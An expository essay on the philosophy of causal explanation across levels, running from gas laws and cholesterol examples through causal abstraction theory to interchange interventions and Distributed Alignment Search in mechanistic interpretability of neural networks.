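Each molecule in a gas has three coordinates of position and three of momentum, so a complete description of a mole takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. To work out the pressure of a mole of an ideal gas, however, we need only its temperature T and volume V:

p = RT/V,

where R is the gas constant, about 8.3 joules per degree. At 300 kelvin in 0.025 cubic metres, the pressure is about 100,000 pascals, roughly that of the atmosphere.

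The molecules matter to the pressure, since doubling all their speeds would quadruple it. Faster molecules hit the walls both harder and more often, so the pressure depends on the square of their speed:

p = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V.

N is the number of molecules, m the mass of each and ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds. The temperature is proportional to m⟨v²⟩, so fixing the temperature and volume also fixes the pressure. Swapping the velocities of two molecules, or slowing one down and speeding another up without changing their total energy, would change neither the temperature nor the pressure.

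This derivation assumes that the molecules move equally in all directions. If they all moved parallel to the container's floor, they would briefly exert no pressure on it, whatever the temperature. Woodward allows for such exceptions, which make up an extremely small share of the possible arrangements.

Details that are irrelevant to one effect may be relevant to another. If we replaced the helium in a container with the same number of hydrogen molecules at the same temperature, the pressure would hardly change. But near room temperature, warming a mole of gas by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules for helium and about 20.5 joules for hydrogen, partly because hydrogen molecules rotate. Temperature and volume are therefore not enough to explain how much heat a gas absorbs, and Woodward notes that a full explanation requires quantum mechanics.

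### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol fails the test because its two main components have opposite effects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person's risk of heart disease is

risk = 0.2 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL,

and that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 25 |
| 120 | 80 | 200 | 16 |
| 160 | 50 | 210 | 27 |
| 150 | 60 | 210 | 24 |

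"Set total cholesterol to 200" has no single effect, because the risk can be 25 or 16. From the first row, raising the total to 210 can even make the risk go up or down. Since HDL is the total minus LDL, we can rewrite the formula as

risk = 0.3 × LDL − 0.1 × total.

With the total fixed, each extra unit of LDL replaces a unit of HDL and adds 0.3 to the risk. LDL would drop out of this formula only if LDL and HDL had exactly the same effect on risk.

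Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. Their figures imply an overall rate of about 0.48, so bringing someone's total to medium could greatly increase or reduce their risk of heart disease. A randomized trial of one drug would give a single answer, without revealing that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on heart disease.

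Observing people without intervening could be just as misleading. If everyone in a town had three times as much LDL as HDL, measuring LDL as well as total cholesterol would not improve predictions of their risk. But a drug that changed the ratio and not the total would still change their risk. This is why the definition of conditional irrelevance refers to interventions rather than correlations.

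Despite this failure, we can still replace LDL and HDL with a single, coarser variable. The variable 2 × LDL − HDL, which is 250 in the first row of the table and 160 in the second, works because the risk is always a tenth of it. However, it is suited only to this effect. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that a medium total gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on another disease that only HDL causes.

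Exact conditional irrelevance would require the two kinds of cholesterol to have exactly equal effects, which may seem an unlikely coincidence. Standard methods for inferring causes from statistics assume that such coincidences do not occur, and Spirtes and Scheines have to modify this assumption to allow for them. In a gas, though, mechanics explains why only the average matters, so it is not a coincidence. Exact irrelevance is more credible when scientists can explain it this way than when they have merely failed to find a difference.

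### Partial autonomy

Robertson uses conditional irrelevance to explain why biologists can ignore most of physics even though organisms consist of atoms. She argues that physics does make a difference to biology (atoms would not be stable under classical physics), but that much of its detail makes no further difference once we know the relevant biological facts. If biologists ignored that detail only because the calculations are too hard, their success would look like luck.

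On her account, a higher-level fact A is autonomous from a lower-level fact b, given another higher-level fact B, if b makes a difference to A but makes no further difference once we take B into account. For example, the motion of the molecules in a kettle affects whether the water boils, but once we know that the water is at 100 °C under normal pressure, we do not need to know how each molecule is moving.

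This autonomy is partial because the lower level still limits what can happen at the higher one. For example, some theories of matter would not give rise to the ideal gas law. Autonomy also belongs to particular facts rather than whole sciences. Evolutionary biology does not need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate, but Robertson thinks that explaining how they navigate requires it.

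Autonomy can also have exceptions. Robertson imagines that Sophie the pigeon pecks at every red target except those with a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres. If red runs from 620 to 750 nanometres and an experimenter picks a whole number in that range at random, there is a 130 in 131 chance that Sophie will peck. We can remove the exception by excluding 653 nanometres from the claim. Robertson compares this to saying that water boils at 100 °C only under normal pressure.

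She is not quite right that no such qualification could rescue the claim that total cholesterol causes heart disease. Among people whose HDL is 50, a total of 200 always means an LDL of 150 and a risk of 25. But then there is only one way to reach each total, so using the total no longer leaves out any detail. By contrast, excluding one wavelength still leaves 130 ways for a target to be red. The two cases therefore seem to differ in how much variation remains after we exclude the exceptions.

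A theory can also be more or less autonomous. Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, gives the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To apply them, physicists need a few numbers that depend on the molecules, such as the fluid's viscosity, but for many purposes they need no other information about the molecules.

Fodor argued that psychology is autonomous because neurobiologists cannot reduce it to their own theories. Robertson and Woodward both hold that a theory can be autonomous even if it can be reduced. For example, we can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules and still ignore the details of that motion when we use the law.

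### Why multiple realizability is not enough

Putnam and Fodor based their case for the autonomy of higher-level sciences on multiple realizability. But multiple realizability is not enough to justify ignoring lower-level detail. For example, many mixtures of LDL and HDL add up to a total cholesterol of 200, and the risk of heart disease still depends on the mixture.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the causes of disease. In an example she takes from Sober, smoking causes lung cancer through different carcinogens in different cigarettes. Sober argued in 1999 that the particular carcinogen explains an individual smoker's cancer, and that leaving it out is a matter of taste. Ross replies that biologists often want to explain why a disease occurs across a whole population. Suppose smoking causes 90 cases of lung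 cancer in a town, with three carcinogens each responsible for 30. Removing one carcinogen would prevent 30 cases, while stopping people from smoking would prevent all 90. Smoking therefore explains more of the cases than any one carcinogen does.

But the cause that explains most cases is not always at a higher level. Between 75 and 300 different mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. They all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, which explains the loss of sight in all or most patients, so the common cause is at the level of cells. Unlike the carcinogens, the mutations are not different realizations of one higher-level cause. In other diseases, the causes may converge on the product of a gene or on a brain circuit. Ross concludes that the right level depends on where researchers find a common cause, so multiple realizability does not make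 higher-level explanations autonomous in any strong sense.

Ross's argument for citing smoking as the cause is less secure, because a list of all the carcinogens would cover the same 90 cases. She objects that scientists rarely give such lists, and that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on "this carcinogen or that one". The second objection does not apply if each carcinogen has its own variable, as Woodward recommended for the causes of a pigeon's pecking. Such a model could also predict the effect of a filter that removed only one of them. Ross also objects that the list would not explain why different carcinogens have the same effect. That is true, but why they have the same effect is a different question from why people in the town get lung cancer.

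### Downward causation

The voltage across a neuron's membrane is a property of the whole membrane, and the sodium channels are parts of the membrane, so the voltage is at a higher level than the channels in the part-whole sense. In Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, the voltage affects how easily ions pass through the channels, and the flow of ions in turn changes the voltage. Woodward regards the voltage's effect on the channels as downward causation, from a higher-level variable to a lower-level one.

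Craver, Bechtel and the philosopher John Heil object that a whole cannot act on its own parts. Woodward agrees that the movement of a body of water does not cause one of its own molecules to move. But voltage and conductance are variables, and although a channel is part of the membrane, its conductance (how easily ions pass through it) is not part of the membrane's voltage. Woodward thinks two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other if we can set each independently of the other, which is his condition for choosing variables.

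Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments showed that the voltage meets this condition. They used a device called a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels do. This removes the channels' influence on the voltage and leaves only the influence of the voltage on the channels. The conductance to sodium is

g = I/(V − E),

where I is the sodium current, V the voltage and E the voltage at which the net flow of sodium stops. By measuring the current at different voltages, experimenters can find out how the conductance depends on the voltage. They can also change the conductance by altering the channels while the clamp keeps the voltage constant.

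Woodward then uses conditional irrelevance to justify calling the voltage the cause. Many arrangements of electric charge along the membrane give the same voltage. If these arrangements affected the channels differently, "set the voltage to −20 mV" would be as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 200". The Hodgkin–Huxley model predicts the overall shape of the nerve impulse without describing the arrangements, which is good evidence that, at a given voltage, the arrangement makes little difference to that shape.

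Another of Woodward's examples is less convincing. A monkey's rank in its troop affects its level of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and raising its serotonin with a drug can raise its rank. To test the effect of rank on serotonin, Woodward suggests moving a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller rivals, where its rank will rise. But the move would also change the monkey's companions and surroundings, which might affect its serotonin independently of its rank. Researchers would need to raise its rank in several ways and check that the effect was the same each time. The voltage clamp avoids most of this problem because it controls the voltage directly.

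### What a critic can still deny

A critic can accept all the results of the voltage-clamp experiments and still deny that they show downward causation. Craver and colleagues could treat the voltage as one stage in the mechanism of the nerve impulse and an ordinary cause of the next stage. The disagreement is mostly about the word "downward".

Someone who accepts Kim's exclusion argument can say that the electric charges do all the causing and that the voltage is just a convenient summary of them. Conditional irrelevance does not refute this, because its definition requires the charges to make a difference to the channels. Only their exact arrangement must make no further difference once the voltage is fixed. Woodward can fairly reply that we lose nothing by naming the voltage as the cause, but to show that the charges are not also a cause, he would need a further premise, such as Yablo's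 claim that causes must be proportional to their effects.

A critic can also doubt that the condition ever holds exactly. A channel responds to its local electric field, which might vary between arrangements that give the same overall voltage. Woodward allows weaker versions, in which the condition holds for most realizations or for the most likely ones, or the higher-level variables account for most of the variation in the effect. Small, fast fluctuations might also matter only briefly before they settle down.

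He acknowledges that relaxing the condition brings back some ambiguity. If every available diet lowered LDL and HDL in the same proportion, total cholesterol would satisfy the version of the condition that considers only likely realizations. It would fail again if someone invented a drug that raised HDL alone. How much inexactness is acceptable therefore depends partly on which interventions people might carry out.

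The condition may hold for some of the effects we want to explain but not for others. The Hodgkin–Huxley model ignores the spatial structure of a neuron, so it cannot explain how the neuron's branches behave. For that, neuroscientists use models that divide a neuron into as many as 1,000 compartments, but combining these into a model of the whole neuron would take too much computation. Woodward thinks such limits help explain why scientists need coarse models, and that conditional irrelevance explains why those models can succeed.

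Sometimes there may be no suitable coarse variable. Woodward cites a 2006 model of major depression in men by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and colleagues. It includes genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent, and holding any one of these fixed does not make the others irrelevant. In such cases, researchers have to combine causes from several levels in one explanation.

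## A mathematical test for agreement between levels

Conditional irrelevance concerns one effect at a time, but scientists often want to replace a whole detailed model, in which many variables affect one another, with a simpler one. Mostly since 2017, computer scientists have developed a mathematical test for when this is safe. The test defines a relation they call causal abstraction. Roughly, a simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it correctly predicts the results of interventions on the detailed one.

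### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which gives its value in terms of the other variables and of factors outside the model. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Let B₁ and B₂ equal 1 when the bulbs are on, and let D equal 1 when there is daylight. The room is light (L = 1) if at least one of them equals 1:

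L = B₁ or B₂ or D.

The daylight and the positions of the switches are outside factors. If each bulb is on half the time and there is daylight half the time, independently, the room is dark one time in eight.

We intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. Removing the first bulb sets B₁ to 0, and the room is then dark one time in four. The model also includes a list of allowed interventions. For example, someone who can reach the bulbs but not the switches can remove either bulb or both, but can't turn one on.

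A simpler model might replace B₁ and B₂ with N, the number of bulbs that are on. Removing both bulbs then corresponds to setting N to 0. But removing only the first bulb doesn't correspond to setting N to any single value, because N could be 0 or 1 depending on whether the second bulb is on. We can use the simpler model only if we remove both bulbs or neither.

### Two routes to the same prediction

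To compare two models, we need an alignment map, written τ, which assigns each state of the detailed model to a state of the simple one. We also need a rule ω that translates interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P(detailed state | do(i))) = P(simple state | do(ω(i))).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result. On the right, we coarsen the intervention and then carry it out in the simple model. If we remove both bulbs from the detailed model, the room is light only when there is daylight, which is half the time. If we set N to 0 in the simple model, the room is also light half the time, so the two results agree.

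The translation has to meet two conditions. Every intervention on the simple model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that each one describes something a person could do. The translation must also respect the order in which people can combine interventions. Suppose the first bulb is always on. Removing the second bulb then sets N to 1, and removing both sets it to 0. In the room, we can remove the second bulb and then the first. But in the simple model, we would have to undo "set N to 1" before we could "set N to 0". Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such translations.

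They also prove that averages can pass the test. Suppose two causes W₁ and W₂ affect two outcomes:

Z₁ = 3W₁ + W₂

Z₂ = W₁ + 3W₂.

Raising either cause by one unit raises the sum of the outcomes by 4, so the average outcome is always four times the average cause. If W₁ and W₂ are 2 and 6, the outcomes are 12 and 20. If both causes are 4, both outcomes are 16. The average outcome is 16 in both cases. Total cholesterol fails the test because its two components have unequal effects, and Rubenstein and colleagues think this is why early diet studies gave conflicting results.

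### What Beckers and Halpern tightened

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformation is too easy to achieve. One reason is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference between models. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. We control one switch, and a neighbour upstairs keeps flipping the other at random. Whichever way we set our switch, the light is on half the time. A model in which our switch is disconnected and the light comes on at random gives the same probabilities, so it counts as an exact transformation, even though our switch would control the light if the neighbour left the other one alone.

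Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to agree whatever the probabilities of the outside factors, which excludes the disconnected switch. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a related fault, in which an alignment map shuffles equally probable states in a way that has no causal meaning but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The later definition in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the objection because agreement in its framework does not depend on the probabilities.

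Another loophole is that we can choose how interventions in the two models correspond. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, so that the lamp is on when the switch is up and off when it is down, while in another model the two are unconnected. We allow only interventions that set the switch in the first model, and only those that set both to matching values in the second. If we translate "switch up" as "switch up and lamp on", the models agree, and each counts as an abstraction of the other.

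Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by deriving the translation from the alignment map. A detailed intervention corresponds to a simple one only if the map takes the states compatible with the detailed intervention to exactly the states compatible with the simple one. In their example, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the simple model includes only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total. Making one person vote yes leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible. This corresponds to no intervention in the simple model, where an intervention either fixes a group's total or leaves it unrestricted. The simple model can still predict the effect of an advertisement if the advertisement influences everyone in a group in the same way.

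The test also requires every state of the simple model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. Otherwise, someone could add an imaginary switch to the simple model, assume it is always on, and let the model behave arbitrarily when the switch is off.

A stricter version, strong abstraction, requires the simple model to allow every combination of values of its variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this as the ordinary case. Suppose we describe a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the upper half is entirely black, the left half contains at least 2,500 black pixels. We cannot set the two numbers independently, so the description is not a strong abstraction. Woodward's independence criterion for choosing variables excludes it for the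 same reason.

However, strong abstraction also excludes some useful models. We can describe a moving object by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, mgh, instead of its mass m, speed v and height h. Setting the mass to 2 kg fixes neither energy, because the speed and height could have any values, so it counts as no intervention under the translation rule. Yet doubling the mass of a particular moving object doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern keep a weaker definition for such cases, which lets us restrict the allowed interventions to those that set mass, speed and height together.

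They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind. Here, each variable in the simple model stands for its own group of detailed variables. The groups do not overlap, and any leftover detailed variables are ignored.

### Dropping and merging

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that we can build the alignment for any constructive abstraction in three steps. We drop some variables, merge others into groups, and then merge some of the values that each group can take. One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three units between the inputs and the output:

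y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₃ = x₁ + x₂

output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃).

For the inputs 7 and 3, the units have the values 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7.

| Step | Result | With inputs 7 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop y₃ | Output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂) | ½(4 + 0 + 7 + 3) = 7 |
| Merge y₁ and y₂ | One variable, whose value is a pair | (4, 0) |
| Merge the values of the pair | y = 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, otherwise y = 0 | y = 1 |

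In the final model, the output is x₁ when y is 1 and x₂ when y is 0, which is how most people would describe finding the larger number. Geiger and colleagues connect dropping variables and merging values to the philosophy of causation. Dropping a variable depends on stability, because the remaining relations must hold whatever value the dropped variable takes. Merging values is like treating scarlet and crimson as red when explaining why a pigeon pecks.

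They present the final model as an abstraction of the network, which is true only if we restrict the interventions. The two give the same output for every pair of inputs. But suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and an experimenter sets y₁ to 4 and y₂ to 0. The network's output is then ½(4 + 0 + 3) = 3.5. In the final model, the same intervention sets y to 1, so the output is x₁, which is 1. The mismatch comes from merging the values, not from the first two steps. Merging discards the size of the difference between the inputs, which the network uses to calculate its output.

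### Interchange interventions

To test a simple model of a system's inner workings, an experimenter has to choose what values to give the system's parts. An arbitrary value may be one that the part never has in normal use, and the simple model may have nothing that corresponds to it. An interchange intervention avoids this by using the value the part has when the system runs on another input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result as the output for one input, the base, when chosen variables are set to the values they would have for another input, the source.

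Suppose a simple model adds three numbers by first calculating s = a + b and then s + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 7), s is 9 and the output is 16. If we run the model on the base but replace its s with the one from the source, the output should be

9 + 3 = 12.

Suppose two systems both add three numbers, a, b and c, correctly. One stores a + b in a certain place and then adds c. The other stores b + c there and then adds a.

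| | Stored on base | Stored on source | Normal output on base | Normal output on source | Output on base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 3 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| System that stores a + b | 3 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| System that stores b + c | 5 | 12 | 6 | 16 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The system that stores b + c fails the test, although its normal answers are always right. The test covers only the place where the experimenter made the swap, so a system that fails could still store a + b somewhere else.

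A single successful swap is weak evidence. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), the simple model would have predicted 9 + 3 = 12, and the system that stores b + c would have given 1 + 11 = 12. The two results match whenever a and c change by the same amount between the two inputs. Experimenters therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the system's output matches the simple model's prediction.

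The accuracy depends on the choice of inputs. If a, b and c are random digits from 0 to 9, the simple model correctly predicts the output of the system that stores b + c after only 6.7 per cent of swaps. If they are all random choices between 0 and 1, it is right after 37.5 per cent, because chance matches are more common. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing and the accuracy is 100 per cent. As Geiger and colleagues note, accuracy then measures only how often the model and the system give the same answers without a swap.

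They also use the inputs to complete the alignment map. For each input, they map the part's state to the value that the simple model has on that input. This can lead to a contradiction. The system that stores b + c stores 5 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 3), but a + b is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. The stored 5 would have to map to both 3 and 4, so that part of the system can't be aligned with a + b.

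For a small system, a computer can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues designed a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes. It outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The simple model first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. If the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square, the output is "false". If we replace the values of the units for the first pair with those they take for a square and a triangle, neither pair counts as a match, and the output should become "true". With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Their code checks all of these, and the network passes every one. For a network that takes photographs or sentences, experimenters can try only a sample.

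### The link to conditional irrelevance

Any exact transformation entails a form of conditional irrelevance. Suppose two detailed interventions, l₁ and l₂, both count as the same simple intervention u. By the definition,

τ(P(detailed state | do(l₁))) = P(simple state | do(u)) = τ(P(detailed state | do(l₂))).

If E is an effect that appears in the simple model, it follows that

P(E | do(l₁)) = P(E | do(l₂)).

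Once u is fixed, E does not depend on which of the two detailed interventions produced u. Suppose a system keeps a and b in separate places, and our simple model includes only their sum. Setting a and b to 4 and 5 then counts as the same intervention as setting them to 2 and 7. If c is 3, the output must be 12 in both cases.

The network that finds the larger number fails this requirement when we intervene on its middle units. Setting y₁ and y₂ to 4 and 0 counts as the same intervention as setting them to 1 and 0, since both make y equal 1. But with inputs 1 and 2, the first gives an output of 3.5 and the second gives 2.

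This conclusion is weaker than Woodward's criterion in some respects. It covers only the interventions we have allowed, and in an interchange test these set only states that some input produces. It also covers effects only as the simple model describes them. If that model includes only whether a room is light, two interventions could both make it light, but to different degrees. Finally, Woodward requires both the higher-level and the lower-level variables to make some difference to the effect, but a model in which nothing affects anything can be an exact transformation of another such model.

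When there is only one cause and one effect, the reasoning also works in reverse. If every detailed state that counts as u has the same effect, we can write a simple equation that gives the effect for each value of u. The mathematical test is most useful when a model has several variables, because the simple equations then have to work together.

### Passing at several levels

The test does not select a level, because an unaltered copy of the detailed model always passes. Leaving every state and intervention unchanged makes the two routes identical. Rubenstein and colleagues regard this as a sanity check, since a definition under which a model was inconsistent with itself would be useless. But it means that a model can pass the test without leaving out any irrelevant detail.

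A table of inputs and outputs also passes the test, as long as we intervene only on the inputs. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping any variables that nobody intervenes on from a model without feedback loops gives an exact transformation. A table for adding three digits needs 1,000 rows. It is equally correct for the system that stores a + b and the one that stores b + c, so it doesn't explain how either one works.

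For the system that stores a + b, a description that replaces every number with "odd" or "even" also passes the test. Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether the numbers in it are odd, so both routes always agree. This system therefore has at least four exact descriptions: the copy, the two-step sum, the odd-and-even version and the table. The test usefully rules out the claim that the system stores b + c in that place, but it does not rank these four descriptions.

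Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. We could prefer the description that takes the fewest bits, but we would then choose the odd-and-even version over the two-step sum. Someone who wants to know what happens when the stored number changes from 9 to 11 needs the two-step sum, because 9 and 11 are both odd. As with proportionality, the choice depends partly on which effects we want to explain.

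### Approximate abstraction

Many useful descriptions fail the exact test. Suppose we round numbers down to the nearest ten before adding them. For 12 and 13, the exact sum is 25, which rounds down to 20, and the rounded numbers also add up to 10 + 10 = 20. For 14 and 17, the exact sum is 31, which rounds down to 30, but the rounded numbers still add up to 20. The rounded model is wrong whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more.

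In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure how far apart the results of the two routes can be. They choose a distance measure between states of the simple model, compare the results of the two routes for every allowed intervention and every set of outside factors, and take the largest distance as the error. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. The rounded model has an error of 10.

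One example from Beckers and colleagues is a model of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean, that Chalupka and colleagues derived in 2016. The detailed model includes wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The simple model has one variable for the wind pattern and another for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The simple model's predictions are informative but imperfect, which Beckers and colleagues think is normal for high-level models in science.

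An approximate abstraction guarantees only approximate irrelevance. If the error is at most α, two detailed interventions that count as the same simple one can have results up to 2α apart under the same outside conditions, because the two results can differ from the prediction by α in opposite directions.

The size of the error depends on several choices that the mathematics does not determine, including the measure of distance. Beckers and colleagues leave this measure open because one researcher may care about errors in predicting people's heights but not their gender, while another may care about the reverse. Interchange intervention accuracy treats all wrong outputs alike, so if the correct output is 12, it penalizes 13 as much as 1,000.

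Another choice is how to combine the errors. If all last digits are equally likely, the rounded model is wrong for 45 per cent of pairs of numbers, always by 10. Its worst error is 10, its average error is 4.5 and its accuracy is 55 per cent. The worst error matters more to someone who has to guarantee a result, and the average error to someone who will use the model many times.

Researchers also have to decide which interventions to count, and how heavily. For example, the rounded model would never be wrong if every number ended in a digit from 0 to 4. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could do this by making one corner extremely hot and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan warms the air fairly evenly. They therefore let researchers weight each detailed intervention by how likely it is to be the one that happens. This is sensible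 for a room with such a heater, but the result may not apply to a room with a different one.

Geiger and colleagues leave the researcher to choose a cutoff for how much error to tolerate. An accuracy of 40 per cent can be weak evidence for an explanation. If the inputs were all 0 or 1, for example, the claim that a system stores a + b would score almost that well even if the system really stored b + c.

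## Explaining artificial neural networks at different levels

Interchange interventions are one of the tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Chris Olah coined the field's name, which first appeared publicly in posts that he and other OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. At the time, most attempts to explain image-recognition networks used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Olah wanted to distinguish these methods from his own work, which explained what a network's units do in terms of its weights.

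Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that "mechanistic" has since acquired four meanings. Researchers use it for:

- work that finds the causal steps inside a network between its input and its output
- any work that describes a network's insides, such as its weights or activations
- work by the community that grew out of Olah's posts and AI safety research
- all work on explaining AI systems, especially language models.

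Only the first meaning requires a causal claim. Under the third, whether an experiment is mechanistic can depend on who carried it out. The first meaning is also closer to Woodward's account of mechanisms than to that of Machamer and colleagues, because it treats a mechanism as a function from the values of some variables to the values of others and doesn't mention activities.

Some researchers prefer a stricter definition, on which a mechanistic explanation has to trace the whole path from input to output. Describing induction heads would not be enough. These are parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after A B A B A. They find an earlier A and attend to what followed it. A complete explanation would also cover how the model detects that the text repeats and how attending to B leads it to predict B. Machamer and colleagues call an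 explanation with such gaps a sketch, which seems more accurate than saying it isn't mechanistic at all.

### Units, directions, circuits and algorithms

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position, using units that add up weighted inputs.

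The simplest parts to study are single units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes early work on image networks which suggested that one unit might stand for red and another for a vertical edge. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit.

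Researchers also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units' activations. The same units can contribute to many directions, so a direction is a coarser variable rather than a part of the network. A circuit, by contrast, is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Unlike an algorithm, it specifies which components carry out the computation.

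Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for what that thing represents, which causes confusion. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the two. In the first sense, a "Texas feature" is a pattern of activation. How the network stores that pattern is a different question from whether it represents Texas. From here on, "feature" means the thing inside the network.

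Even a feature that matches a concept perfectly may have no effect on the network's output. Researchers often look for such a feature by training a probe, a small separate program that tries to read a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, even though the information in the ripples has no function in the pond. A probe's success shows only that the activations correlate with the property, so researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses that information.

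### Finding a variable spread over many units

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first calculating s = a + b. It then mixes s and c across two units:

h₁ = 0.8s − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6s + 0.8c

output = 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂.

The output always equals s + c, but neither unit holds s. We can look for s with the same swap as before, from the source (4, 5, 7) to the base (1, 2, 3). If we have found s, the output should become 12.

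| What we swap | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| The first unit | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.48 |
| The second unit | 0.6 | 11.0 | 15.52 |
| The combination 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12 |

The last swap works because 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ always equals s. We set this combination to 9 and leave 0.8h₂ − 0.6h₁, which equals c, at 3.

Nobody knows the right combination in a real network beforehand, so researchers use a computer to search for it. The best-known method is Distributed Alignment Search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023. The researcher first writes a simple model, picks one of its variables, and chooses a layer of the network and a number of directions to search for. The computer starts with arbitrary directions at right angles to one another. It takes the network's values along those directions for a source input and substitutes them into the network's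 run on a base input. It then compares the output with the simple model's prediction and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. It repeats this with many pairs of inputs, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The result is a learned alignment map for that variable. The method can only find variables that somebody has already thought of. Success on the training pairs is weaker evidence than success on new pairs, because training selects directions that make those swaps succeed. More than one alignment can also pass the same test.

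### Different models for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger applied this method to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without a mistake, then tested seven simple causal models at each layer. Three of these have a variable for one of the numbers, three for the sum of a pair, and one for the total.

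Up to the fourth layer, they could find each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could find only the total. The layers between did not switch neatly, and every model except the one with only the total was right about some swaps and wrong about others. Among the models that sum a pair of numbers, the one that sums the first two did best, probably because GPT-2 has no access to the third number when it processes the second. The model with only the total passed at every layer, but it is no more informative than a table of inputs and outputs.

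If 70 per cent of swaps succeed, the explanation might be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar and colleagues try to do better by using different simple models for different inputs. A combined model could, for example, represent the network as first adding the first two numbers in some sums and the last two in others. They assign inputs that no informative model fits to the model with only the total. They measure the accuracy of the swaps and the share of inputs that an informative model covers.

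In a second task, GPT-2 small had to classify 64 expressions, such as "not (not true and false)", as true or false. When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap at the tenth layer to succeed, no single model covered more than half of the expressions. One combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, every model covered all 64 expressions, so combining them gave no advantage. In the addition task, which has 1,000 inputs, combinations also covered more than single models when the required accuracy was 90 per cent or higher.

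This suggests that the network treats some inputs differently from others, but it does not explain why. The procedure sorts inputs by whether their swaps succeed, not by a property such as the size of the first number. It also checks only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. Suppose two models cover 28 expressions each. There are 56² = 3,136 ways to choose a base and a source, but only 2 × 28² = 1,568 stay within one group, so the accuracy covers only half of the possible swaps. A rule that specified in advance which model applies to which input would be much better evidence.

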